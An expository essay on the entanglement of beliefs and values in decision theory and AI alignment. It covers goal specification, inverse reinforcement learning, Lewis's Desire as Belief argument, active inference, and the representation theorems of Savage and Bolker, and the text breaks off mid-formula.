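# Beliefs and values in AI alignment: specifying goals and inferring preferences from behaviour

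## Beliefs, values and the two problems they raise for alignment

Decision theory, like most everyday explanations of behaviour, traces an action to the agent's beliefs and values. A belief, or credence, is the agent's estimate of how the world is or will be. It is often expressed as a probability and can be correct or mistaken. A value, which philosophers also call a desire and economists call a preference, is what the agent wants to be the case. AI alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, relies on this distinction in two tasks. People who build a system have to give it a goal, and people who want to know what a person or system wants usually have to infer it from behaviour. Both tasks are harder than they look because many different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same action.

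A forum post, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn, who want their money to do as much good as possible. At first both give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. They have considered funding research on AI alignment, but they put its chance of working at 0.001% and count success as equal to saving 10 billion lives. That makes 100,000 lives in expectation, fewer than they think the malaria charity could save. Later, both switch to alignment research. April now thinks the problem is more tractable and gives the research a 10% chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about the importance of the far future have persuaded her to count success as equal to saving 100 trillion lives. Both calculations now give 1 billion lives in expectation,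 so the two donors behave the same way even though April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

New evidence can lead them to act differently. Suppose a careful study of the field's record convinces both women that the chance of success is 0.001%. April's figure falls back to 100,000 lives, and she returns to bed nets. Autumn already believed the chance was that low, so she keeps funding research. Good news also affects them differently, though less visibly. Suppose a result is 100 times more likely if the research is going to work than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then multiplies the odds of success by 100. April's odds go from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%, while Autumn's probability rises to about 0.1%.

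| | Chance of success | Lives at stake | Expected lives | After the sceptical study | After the good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10% | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100,000 | about 9.2 billion |
| Autumn | 0.001% | 100 trillion | 1 billion | 1 billion | about 100 billion |

April's estimate can never exceed 10 billion expected lives, since no probability exceeds 1. Someone who saw only the grants would still notice no change after the good news, until a rival cause worth, say, 50 billion expected lives drew April away. A convincing argument that people in the far future count for little would have the opposite effect to the sceptical study. Autumn would go back to funding bed nets, and April would have no reason to switch.

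A comment under the post makes the same point about a startup. A founder might find it more comfortable to believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in the true 10% chance of making $9 billion. If dollars measure what she cares about, the two have the same expected value. But if she then gets evidence that favours success by 2 to 1, the true probability rises from 10% to about 18%, which nearly doubles the venture's expected value, while the comfortable one rises only from 90% to about 95%. To rise by the same proportion, it would have to reach 164%. Overstating a probability and understating the payoff to match therefore doesn't affect today's decision, but it gives the wrong expected value once new evidence arrives.

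### Expected utility

The donors' sums are a simple case of a general formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes o. P_A(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent performs A. U is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The theory tells the agent to choose the act with the highest total. On the usual reading, belief enters through P and value through U. The mathematics doesn't force that reading (P could stand for objective chances, for instance), but it is the one that matters here.

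In the encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order but leave the umbrella at home, because taking it would yield 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. She would also leave it if she kept the original utilities but thought rain only 40% likely, because leaving it would then yield 6 and taking it 5. A neighbour who sees her set off without it can't tell whether she expects a dry day or doesn't much mind getting wet.

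The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, but the unit and the zero point don't. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every comparison between acts unchanged, so anyone who tries to infer a person's utility function from her choices can hope to recover it only up to this kind of rescaling. Using this formula to infer beliefs and values from behaviour also assumes that the formula fits the person. But expected utility theory is primarily an account of how people *should* choose, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it makes faulty predictions about many real decisions.

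The second example in *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, an investor called Bart, raises that worry. Bart holds bonds rather than shares. Perhaps a loss would hurt him badly because the money is his retirement fund, or perhaps he overestimates the chance of a loss because he grew up during a financial crash. Professional traders deliberately use this ambiguity. They often price products as if losses were more likely than they are, because the mathematics is easier when the dislike of risk is built into the probabilities. But Bart's caution may have another explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk-aversion among four challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. If the critics are right, Bart could judge the odds correctly, mind a loss no more than other investors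 do, and still reasonably prefer bonds.

### Direction of fit and the evidence test

The formula gives belief and value separate symbols, but it doesn't specify what makes one state of mind a belief and another a desire. Many philosophers answer with an example that Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose one of the lists has butter on it but the basket holds margarine. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, distinguishes the lists by how each man corrects the mismatch. The detective changes his list, and the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, should change to match the world, which is also the idea behind the common comparison of beliefs to a map and the world to a territory. A desire is like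 the shopping list, and the world should change to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes the two by how they succeed or fail: a belief is true or false, and a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied.

In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a working test. Roughly, when it appears to someone that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to survive and push the person towards making p true. April would give up the 10% figure if a good study contradicted it, but Autumn would still care about future people after learning that they are in danger.

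Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, think the test fails, and their cases are hard to dismiss. Some beliefs survive contrary appearances. Fred sees black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and would let no appearance shake him. Some desires, meanwhile, do not survive them. Sue wants the 49ers, a football team, to succeed, but stops wanting this when they start to lose. Sobel and Copp also find the definition circular. A driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle but still believes that the road is dry, because she recognises the mirage. The appearance therefore has to be one that the person accepts as evidence, and accepting something as evidence against p already involves having a belief. The preprint *Direction of Fit* discusses a sadder case similar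 to Sue's, from the economist Amartya Sen, in which women who knew that they would not get good health care stopped wanting it. The preprint also sketches a possible defence, that Smith wrote only about what beliefs and desires *tend* to do.

The circularity is a serious problem for defining belief, but it matters less for alignment, because we can ask whether a new fact would change a system's behaviour without first defining belief. The counterexamples still apply. Under this test, a stubborn belief counts as a value, and a desire that has weakened in response to poor prospects counts as a belief. It seems safer to treat the test as a norm that better evidence *ought* to change a belief and ought not to change a value. Sobel and Copp accept that different norms govern the two, but deny that this can define them. Some philosophers would reject even the norm, because they think values are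 a kind of belief.

Even as a norm, the test should be restricted to values that don't depend on factual beliefs. April wanted to fund alignment research as a means to something else, and only because she believed the research could work, so a discouraging study would rightly end that desire. Her wish to save lives is a better candidate for a value that evidence should not change. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, takes up a definition that Sen gave in 1967: a value judgment is basic for a person if no conceivable revision of her factual assumptions would make her revise it. Sen's example of one that isn't basic is the judgment that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, which depends on a theory of inflation. If that theory is refuted, someone who held the judgment may fall back on the view that the government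 should do nothing that leads to inflation, which may also depend on factual assumptions.

Sen concludes, and Putnam agrees, that nobody can know when they have reached a basic value this way. A single example can show that a value is not basic, but showing that it is basic would require checking every conceivable set of facts. Numbers on the value side of the formula may therefore depend partly on beliefs. Autumn's figure of 100 trillion lives, for example, combines a moral judgement about how much a future life counts with a forecast of how many future lives there will be. A demographer could halve the figure by revising the forecast, without changing her ethics.

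### Specifying a goal and inferring one

The walker decides about the umbrella only once, but AI systems often make many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers model this with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition model and a reward function. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier affects these probabilities. The reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, and the agent tries to make their sum over time as large as possible on average. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each state, or with what probability. The reward function represents values and the transition model represents beliefs, but the agent plans with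 its own transition model, which may differ from the true one.

A delivery robot has two routes to a customer's door. The road takes four minutes. The bridge takes two when it is open, but when it is closed the robot finds out after one minute, turns back and takes the road, for a total of six. The robot's reward is 10 for the delivery and −1 for each minute, so the road earns 6, and the bridge earns 8 when open and 4 when closed. If q is the probability of a closure, the bridge's expected reward is 8 − 4q. The bridge is closed one day in ten, which makes its expected reward 7.6, yet the robot takes the road every day.

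The robot's owner faces a problem of specification. She wants the robot to have the goal she intended, but she can't tell from the detour whether it does. The robot's transition model may be out of date and put q at 75%, which would make the bridge worth 5 by its calculation. In that case nothing is wrong with the goal, and the owner can fix the problem by giving the robot the closure records. Alternatively, the robot's estimate of closures may be accurate, but its reward function may contain a penalty of 3 for approaching a bridge, left over from an earlier job. The bridge then scores 4.6. Closure records won't help, since even a bridge that never closed would score only 5, so the owner has to correct the reward function and retrain the robot.

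The wrong remedy can do lasting damage. Say the fault is the outdated closure figure, but the owner takes it for a bad goal and adds a bonus of 3 for approaching the bridge. The bridge now scores 8, the robot takes it, and the owner is satisfied. Later the bridge closes for repairs, and the robot receives the news. By its reward function the bridge route is still worth 4 plus the bonus, 7 in all, against 6 for the road, so each day it drives up to the barrier and turns round. Evidence could have corrected the mistaken closure figure. It can't correct the bonus. (The line between informing and retraining is less clean in systems that also learned their facts in training, where it may take more training to correct a fact. The material would differ all the same: closure records in one case, new rewards in the other.)

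In an example this simple, the owner can presumably open the robot up and look. An observer who sees only its daily route faces the problem of inference. The route is the joint result of a reward function and a transition model, and it doesn't reveal either one separately, just as the donors' grants reflected the product of a probability and a stake but not the two factors. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, faces this problem. If the observer assumes that the robot knows how often the bridge closes, he will take the detour as evidence of an aversion to bridges, even if the robot's only fault is an old closure figure.

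People have the same trouble with one another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows both things can predict that he will stay away. Inferring his motives from his absence is much harder, because he might be longing to see Sally and have heard that she was going somewhere else. Guests who notice his absence can't tell which explanation is right unless they also know what he had heard.

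*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* concludes that one needs some information besides behaviour, especially to tell whether an agent whose behaviour has changed has learned something or has come to want something else. One reader replied that the problem is worse, because with sufficiently convoluted rewards every policy is consistent with every state of belief. On that view, an observer needs strong assumptions about an agent to infer anything about what it wants from its behaviour.

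## Whether a value could be a kind of belief

Some philosophers hold that wanting something is a way of believing something. If they are right, an observer would only have to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, because those beliefs would include what it wants. Two versions of this idea are precise enough to test. In the older one, to desire something is to believe that it would be good. The newer one comes from neuroscience and represents an agent's preferences as expectations about what it will observe.

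### Desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis thought, like David Hume, that only desires move people to act. *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) considers a case in which a belief seems to override a desire. An academic department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of the voter's, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter picks Meane because she believes that this would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that desires can be cold as well as warm. The voter feels no enthusiasm for hiring the best philosopher, but she wants to do it. His sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999), states the Humean view in terms of degrees: our actions serve our values according to our credences.

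An opponent can reply that the voter's cold desire is nothing more than her belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis turned that reply into an equation. Let A be any proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that A would be good. If V(A) is how desirable a rational agent finds A, and P gives her probabilities, the Desire as Belief thesis is

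V(A) = P(A°)

In the simplest version, a prospect is either good or not, and desirability runs from 0 to 1. Someone who is 60% sure that hiring Meane would be good therefore desires it to degree 0.6. Lewis's argument doesn't depend on what "good" means. Bradley and Stefánsson, in a 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that someone who thinks values are subjective could read A° as "A would satisfy my desires", and the argument would threaten her view too.

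Lewis tested the equation within the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which assigns a desirability to every proposition. (Several pairs of P and V can fit the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory, so the equation can hold only on a suitable choice of scale.) The desirability of A is an average over the possible worlds in which A is true, weighted by their probability given A:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

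Here w is a complete way things could be, and u(w) is its value to the agent. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, gives a short version of the proof that this formula and the thesis conflict. Suppose the agent learns that A is true. Her values for complete worlds stay the same, and so do the weights P(w | A), because the formula already took A for granted. She therefore finds A exactly as desirable as before, a condition known as Invariance. Her beliefs change by the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, so the new probability of A° is its old probability given A. If the thesis is true both before and after she learns A, it follows that

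P(A° | A) = P(A°)

In other words, whether A would be good has to be probabilistically independent of whether A happens. An agent may start out with beliefs like that, but some ordinary evidence will make the two dependent.

Suppose the voter thinks that Meane has a 50% chance of getting the job, and is 60% sure that the appointment would be good, whether or not it happens. A member of the appointing committee then tells her only that Meane has not been rightly turned down. This rules out one of the four possibilities, that Meane was turned down and the appointment would not have been good. Conditionalisation scales up the probabilities of the other three until they add up to 100%.

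| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Meane is hired, and this is good | 30% | 37.5% |
| Meane is hired, and this is not good | 20% | 25% |
| Meane is turned down, but hiring Meane would have been good | 30% | 37.5% |
| Meane is turned down, and hiring Meane would not have been good | 20% | 0% |

She is now 75% sure that hiring Meane would be good, so according to the thesis her desire should have risen from 0.6 to 0.75. But by Jeffrey's formula it is still 0.6. V(A) averages over the worlds in which Meane is hired, and the news ruled out only worlds in which Meane is turned down, so the good cases still make up 60% of the worlds being averaged.

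Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that loosening the equation to near-equality or mere proportionality would fail as well, because the two sides can differ greatly and in either direction. An agent who kept to the thesis could not update her beliefs as a Bayesian. Lewis thought the case for Bayesian updating was much stronger than the case for the thesis, so he rejected the thesis.

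### Replies to Lewis

In 1989 the philosopher Huw Price proposed a small repair in which desire for A should match the probability that A is good *given that A happens*, or V(A) = P(A° | A). In the hiring example this is 60% both before and after the news, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis's answer, as Campbell reconstructs it in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), was that the repaired equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people with the same beliefs would then all want the same things, which is a much stronger claim than Lewis had set out to discuss. Campbell thinks Price can avoid this by letting each person have her own G. But then two people could agree about every probability and still want different things because they judge outcomes by different standards, and such a personal standard sounds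 very much like a value.

Campbell's own objection is that Lewis assumed something the thesis rules out when he treated A and A° as logically independent, as the table does. Campbell derives from the thesis that P(A°) must always equal a conditional probability, the probability that something good happens given A. But this derivation may help Lewis more than it hurts him. A° is supposed to be a proposition, and Lewis had argued in earlier work that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability. Campbell acknowledges this, but answers that it would be a different argument against the thesis and that the earlier results are controversial.

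Bradley and Stefánsson use a sailing accident to show another fault in the all-or-nothing thesis. Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. Their friends think there is a 90% probability that saving Ann would be good and a 95% probability that saving both would be good. If desire equals probability, the friends want to save both only about 5% more than they want to save Ann alone. Yet after pulling Ann out, they would surely still take considerable risks to save Bob. The thesis accounts for how sure someone is that a rescue would be good, but not for how good she thinks it would be.

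Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, keeps both. He gives up Lewis's equation and says that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected* goodness. If G_i is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = Σ i × P(G_i | A)

This is consistent with decision theory, and for a simple reason. Once worlds are sorted by how good they are, Bradley and Stefánsson show, the equation is just Jeffrey's formula again. But the numbers i now do the work that utilities did before. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept the result, because they can go on disagreeing about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. (Even this thesis has its critics: Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only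 in trivial cases.)

Price and Broome both replace the equation, but Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that its defenders could keep it and reject Invariance by changing the decision theory. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by what would happen if the agent were to do A, whereas Jeffrey's version weights them by how likely they are given the evidence that she does it. These weightings differ in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone, and an open box holds a smaller sum. Taking both boxes doesn't remove the million, but it is strong evidence that the million isn't there. A player who initially thinks the closed box may well be full puts a high causal value on taking both. When she learns that she is taking both, she becomes nearly certain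 that the closed box is empty, and the value drops to about the smaller sum. So learning A can change how desirable A is, contrary to Invariance.

Williams doubts that this saves the thesis. On one common formulation of causal decision theory, the causal and evidential weights are the same for an agent who is certain how outcomes depend on her acts, so Lewis's argument threatens the thesis again. Williams finds one formulation that does block the argument but objects to that formulation on other grounds. Byrne and Hájek also offer two replies that don't depend on causation: Lewis may have refuted the thesis only for hyper-idealised agents, or decision theory may be unable to express what his opponents mean.

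Bradley and Stefánsson also reject Invariance, while working within Jeffrey's theory. On a common reading, his desirabilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be. A tautology is no news, so its desirability stays at zero, and a good thing's desirability falls towards zero as it becomes more certain. Someone almost sure of surviving the day won't be excited to hear that she will. This seems right about news but less so about values, since she still cares whether she lives. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that the ranking of worlds from better to worse need not change when the desirabilities do. Whether Lewis was entitled to Invariance therefore depends on whether V measures how welcome news is or something more stable.

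Williams would look for the mistake in the updating step. Lewis assumed that an agent can rationally take in any proposition as her total evidence, but it isn't obvious that someone could learn that A is true or would be good without changing any of her other views about what is good. Still, the committee member's remark seems to be intelligible news, so a defender of the thesis would have to explain what is wrong with conditionalising on it.

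Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but deny that A° has to be the same proposition before and after the agent changes her mind. "I am tired" expresses different propositions depending on who says it, and perhaps "good" works similarly. On one theory that G. E. Moore described, calling a prospect good means that the speaker approves of it. When the voter's attitudes shift, "hiring Meane would be good" may then express a new proposition, whose probability is 60% rather than 75%. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because almost any desire can be paired with some proposition of the right probability, and nothing makes that proposition a claim about objective goodness. Another worry is that if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we haven't contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who think they have similar minds will treat the difference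 as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

The last page of their paper is the important part for anyone trying to infer values from behaviour. They concede there that the escape may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably meant that desires are distinct from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on those desires. An observer who knew everything the voter believes about that world would still not know what she approves of.

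### Preferences as expectations

Lewis's argument concerns ideally rational agents and beliefs about goodness. Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and its mathematics has no term for desire. An active inference agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. The agent perceives by revising its estimate of the hidden states to fit its observations, and it acts to make its observations fit the model. The theory represents a goal as a prior, a probability distribution that makes the preferred observations likely. For example, an agent that likes warmth has a prior on which it will probably feel warm.

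The agent favours plans with low expected free energy. Roughly, a plan has low expected free energy if it will probably lead to observations that are likely under the preferred distribution, and if it will teach the agent something about the hidden states. The preference part of a plan's score is the average of ln p̃(o) over the observations the agent forecasts, where p̃(o) is the preferred probability of an observation o.

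Control as inference, a framework from reinforcement learning, also treats choosing an action as probabilistic inference, but it keeps reward in a separate term, outside the model of the world. It adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is acting optimally, and the probability of "yes" rises in proportion to the exponential of the reward. The agent assumes that the answer is yes and infers which actions are then probable. In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) compared it formally with active inference and found that the two differ mainly in how value enters the model.

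Suppose an agent expects its room to be at 20 degrees, but the room is at 30. Its expectation is a bell curve centred on 20 with a variance of 4, and its thermometer's errors have a variance of 1. If the expectation is an ordinary belief, Bayes' rule moves the agent's estimate to 28 after a single reading of 30, and to about 29.8 after ten. The mismatch soon disappears, so the agent no longer has a reason to cool the room.

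Now suppose that the agent accepts that the room is at 30 degrees but holds the preferred distribution fixed. The value of ln p̃ is lower at 30 degrees than at 20 by 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5. If the agent can cool the room, and would learn nothing from either option, it will switch on the cooler. A control-as-inference agent with a reward of −(T − 20)² ÷ 8 for a temperature T finds the same difference of 12.5 and prefers the same outcome. The fixed "expectation" of 20 degrees therefore serves as a utility function. One can usually turn a reward function into a preferred distribution by taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to 1. Taking logarithms recovers the rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

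The model therefore needs something to mark which expectations the agent should revise and which it should act to fulfil. Precision, meaning how firmly the agent holds an expectation, is not enough, although defenders of active inference could say that it is the only difference. If the variance around 20 is 0.01 instead of 4, a reading of 30 moves the estimate only to about 20.1. The agent now has a false belief that the room is comfortable instead of a goal to make it so, and if it plans from that belief, it will leave the cooler off.

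Active inference accounts of bodily movement do rely on something similar. The brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives little weight to the evidence that the arm is still down. Reflexes raise the arm until the prediction comes true. In the same way, a reflex connected directly to the thermometer could cool the room. But the agent's wiring still has to make a mismatch about temperature turn on the cooler and a mismatch about, say, the day of the week change its beliefs, so the marker that separates values from beliefs is now in the wiring.

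The agent's expectation of 20 degrees may be true, but its forecast and its preference are still separate. Creatures like this one are usually found at around 20 degrees, because those that strayed too far from it tended to die, and the agent can expect 20 partly because it expects to do something about the heat. If the cooler breaks, a well-informed agent will forecast 30 degrees for the rest of the day, but it will still switch the cooler on as soon as someone repairs it. It must therefore have two distributions over the same temperatures, a forecast that changed with the evidence and a preference that didn't, which is again the difference in direction of fit.

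Some defenders of active inference accept this. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, distinguish models of motor control, which need no desires, from models of decision-making, which they think contain them. They identify terms in the decision models for what the agent desires and how strongly. These terms have the mathematical form of probabilities, but in their view that doesn't make them beliefs in the psychological sense. This seems the best defence of active inference, but it gives up any claim to have dissolved the distinction between beliefs and desires, at least for agents that plan. The common mathematical form does still give an agent a single scale on which to weigh getting what it prefers against finding something out.

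Describing values as a kind of belief doesn't make the observer's task easier. If the agent is in a 30-degree room and leaves the cooler off, its preferred distribution may be centred on 30, or it may be centred on 20 while the agent expects, rightly or wrongly, that the cooler won't work.

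## Whether choices fix one set of probabilities and utilities

The observer of the agent in the hot room saw only one decision. If he could see every choice the agent would make between every pair of options, would exactly one combination of beliefs and values fit them all? Decision theorists have worked on this question since the 1920s, mainly by proving representation theorems. Each theorem assumes conditions on a person's preferences, for instance that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. It shows that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, for some probabilities and utilities. It usually includes a uniqueness clause, which states how much those probabilities and utilities could vary and still fit her choices.

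### From Ramsey's bets to Savage's theorem

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to measure a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. The first step is to find something she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. If she would rather have a holiday than a book, but doesn't mind whether heads wins her the holiday and tails the book or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. If she is then indifferent between getting a bicycle for certain and tossing the coin for the holiday or the book, the bicycle's utility is halfway between theirs, which is 0.5 if the book's is set at 0 and the holiday's at 1. On this scale, a ticket that wins the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the book if it doesn't has an expected utility equal to her probability of rain. If she values the ticket exactly as much as the bicycle,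 she thinks rain is 50% likely.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces two lines of work that the statistician Leonard Savage brought together in 1954. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from betting odds, and de Finetti took the value of money for granted. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, took the probabilities for granted and derived utilities from preferences among gambles. Savage did not assume either the probabilities or the value of money.

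His theory has states of the world, consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. In an example of his that *Context-Dependent Utilities* reproduces, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and ruins all the others if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the others but leaves a saucer to wash. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, states the theorem that Savage proved about such choices. If a person's preferences meet his conditions, there is a utility function u, unique apart from its unit and zero point, and exactly one probability function P, such that she ranks every act f by

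EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

(Savage needed infinitely many states, so his version has an integral instead of a sum.)

Two of his conditions let us compare someone's probabilities through her bets. One is that if she prefers £10 to nothing, she also prefers it supposing that it rains, or that any other event she has a stake in occurs. The other is that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather win £10 on rain than on a home victory at football, she would also rather win £100 on rain.

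These conditions require more than ordinary consistency, because her attitude to money must be much the same in every state. In the formula, the utility of a consequence, u(f(s)), does not depend at all on the state in which she receives it. Savage therefore proved that only one probability function fits her preferences *when paired with a utility function of that kind*.

### When money is worth more in one state than another

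Suppose the walker with the umbrella is indifferent between receiving £1 if it rains tomorrow and receiving £1 if it stays dry. If a pound is equally useful to her in both cases, she must think rain 50% likely. But if she spends her money on outings, and a pound is only a quarter as useful to her on a wet day, she must think rain 80% likely, because 0.8 × ¼ and 0.2 × 1 both equal 0.2.

Bigger or more complicated bets won't tell the two descriptions apart. Let u(x, s) be the utility of a consequence x in state s, choose any positive number a(s) for each state, and define

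P′(s) = a(s) × P(s) / N

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s)

where N is the total of a(s) × P(s) over all the states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, a(s) cancels, and the result is the old product divided by N. The expected utility of every act is therefore the old one divided by N. Since N is the same positive number for every act, the ranking of acts doesn't change. For the walker, a is 4 for rain and 1 for dry weather. Her probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 2 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5, and dividing by that total gives 0.8 and 0.2.

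Baccelli, who credits the economist Edi Karni with often making this observation, concludes that we can therefore infer very little about people's beliefs from their choices. If the walker cares what she will receive when it rains, she must give rain a probability above zero, but her bets can't establish whether she thinks rain is more likely than dry weather.

New evidence doesn't necessarily help either. Evidence distinguished April from Autumn because each of them valued the lives that bed nets save equally whether or not alignment research would work. A third donor might, like Autumn, put the chance of success at 0.001%, but share April's values except that she counts *every* life, including those that bed nets save, about 11,000 times as heavily in a world where the research would work. She would make the same choices as April, who gives the research a 10% chance. They would keep making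 the same choices after any new evidence, provided they agreed how likely that evidence was in each kind of world, because Bayes' rule multiplies both women's odds by the same number. Hardly anyone would believe this description of a real donor. But to reject it, an observer needs a view about which values are plausible, and he can't get that view from her grants.

### The sick wife and the two currencies

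The game theorist Robert Aumann put a more natural version of the objection to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which was published years after Savage's death. A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He may think her chances are even and still prefer a bet on her survival to the same bet on a coin toss, because he would get little joy from the money without her. Someone using Savage's method would wrongly infer that he thinks she is more likely to live than die.

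In Baccelli's example, the husband is a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife wants his professional opinion before she agrees to the operation. In all four versions of the example, £x is worth x to him if she lives, but his attitude to money if she dies differs between versions.

| Mr Smith if she dies | Value of £x to him then | His probability of her death | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 50% | No consistent ranking of events |
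| Ascetic | −x | 33% | Death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 50% | 0% |
| Downhearted | x ÷ 2 | 50% | 33% |

The first two husbands break Savage's conditions, so the observer can at least see from their choices that something is wrong. Suppose the cautious husband can bet either that his wife will die or that she will live and a spinner with five equal sections will land on red. The second event has a probability of 10%. With £100 at stake he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. With £9 at stake he prefers the first, because 0.5 × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is only 0.9. The ascetic would rather not have money if his wife dies, so he prefers a ticket that never pays to one that pays if she dies.

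The last two husbands meet all of Savage's conditions, and their bets look normal. The downhearted husband is indifferent between £1 if his wife lives and £2 if she dies. An observer who assumes that money is equally useful to him either way will conclude that he thinks her survival twice as likely as her death. The devastated husband doesn't care what he receives if she dies, so Savage's method assigns her death a probability of zero. Baccelli also describes an expert on a foreign election who expects one candidate to win, but thinks the result would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter to her. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance.

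Mr Smith's bets are distorted because his wife's death would change the value of money to him. How bad her death is in itself doesn't affect his bets, because he suffers that loss whatever he has bet on. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one state adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act. So his bets can't show how much he wants his wife to live either.

Savage's answer was to describe the consequences more fully. "£50, and my wife has recovered" is a different consequence from "£50, and my wife has died", and once they are listed separately, their utilities needn't depend on anything else. This seems a natural way to describe the husband's situation, but the theorem requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including one that gives him "£50, and my wife has recovered" in the state where she dies. Similarly, the cook would need preferences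 about an act that makes a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. Baccelli also objects that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility altogether. Economists who study insurance routinely assume, with good reason, that the usefulness of money depends on a person's health.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example about currencies. In a two-state version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between $1 if the rate is 100 and $1 if it is 150. An observer who assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to her in both states concludes that she thinks the two rates equally likely. A second observer offers her bets in yen. Since she can exchange currencies freely, she is indifferent between 100 yen if the rate is 100 and 150 yen if it is 150. He assumes that a yen is equally valuable to her in both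 states, and that twice as much money is twice as good. He therefore concludes that her probability p that the rate is 100 satisfies 100p = 150(1 − p), so p is 60%.

Each set of bets satisfies Savage's conditions, and both observers correctly describe the trader's choices. She may also think in terms of what the money will buy, in which case both could be wrong about her beliefs.

### Jeffrey's theory and the Bolker transformation

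Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used against the Desire as Belief thesis, avoids the impossible acts, because "I have £50 and my wife has recovered" is simply one more proposition for the agent to rank. Nobody has to imagine receiving it in a state where she has died. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s, and its uniqueness clause is weaker than Savage's. If probabilities P and desirabilities V fit a person's preferences, so do

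P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

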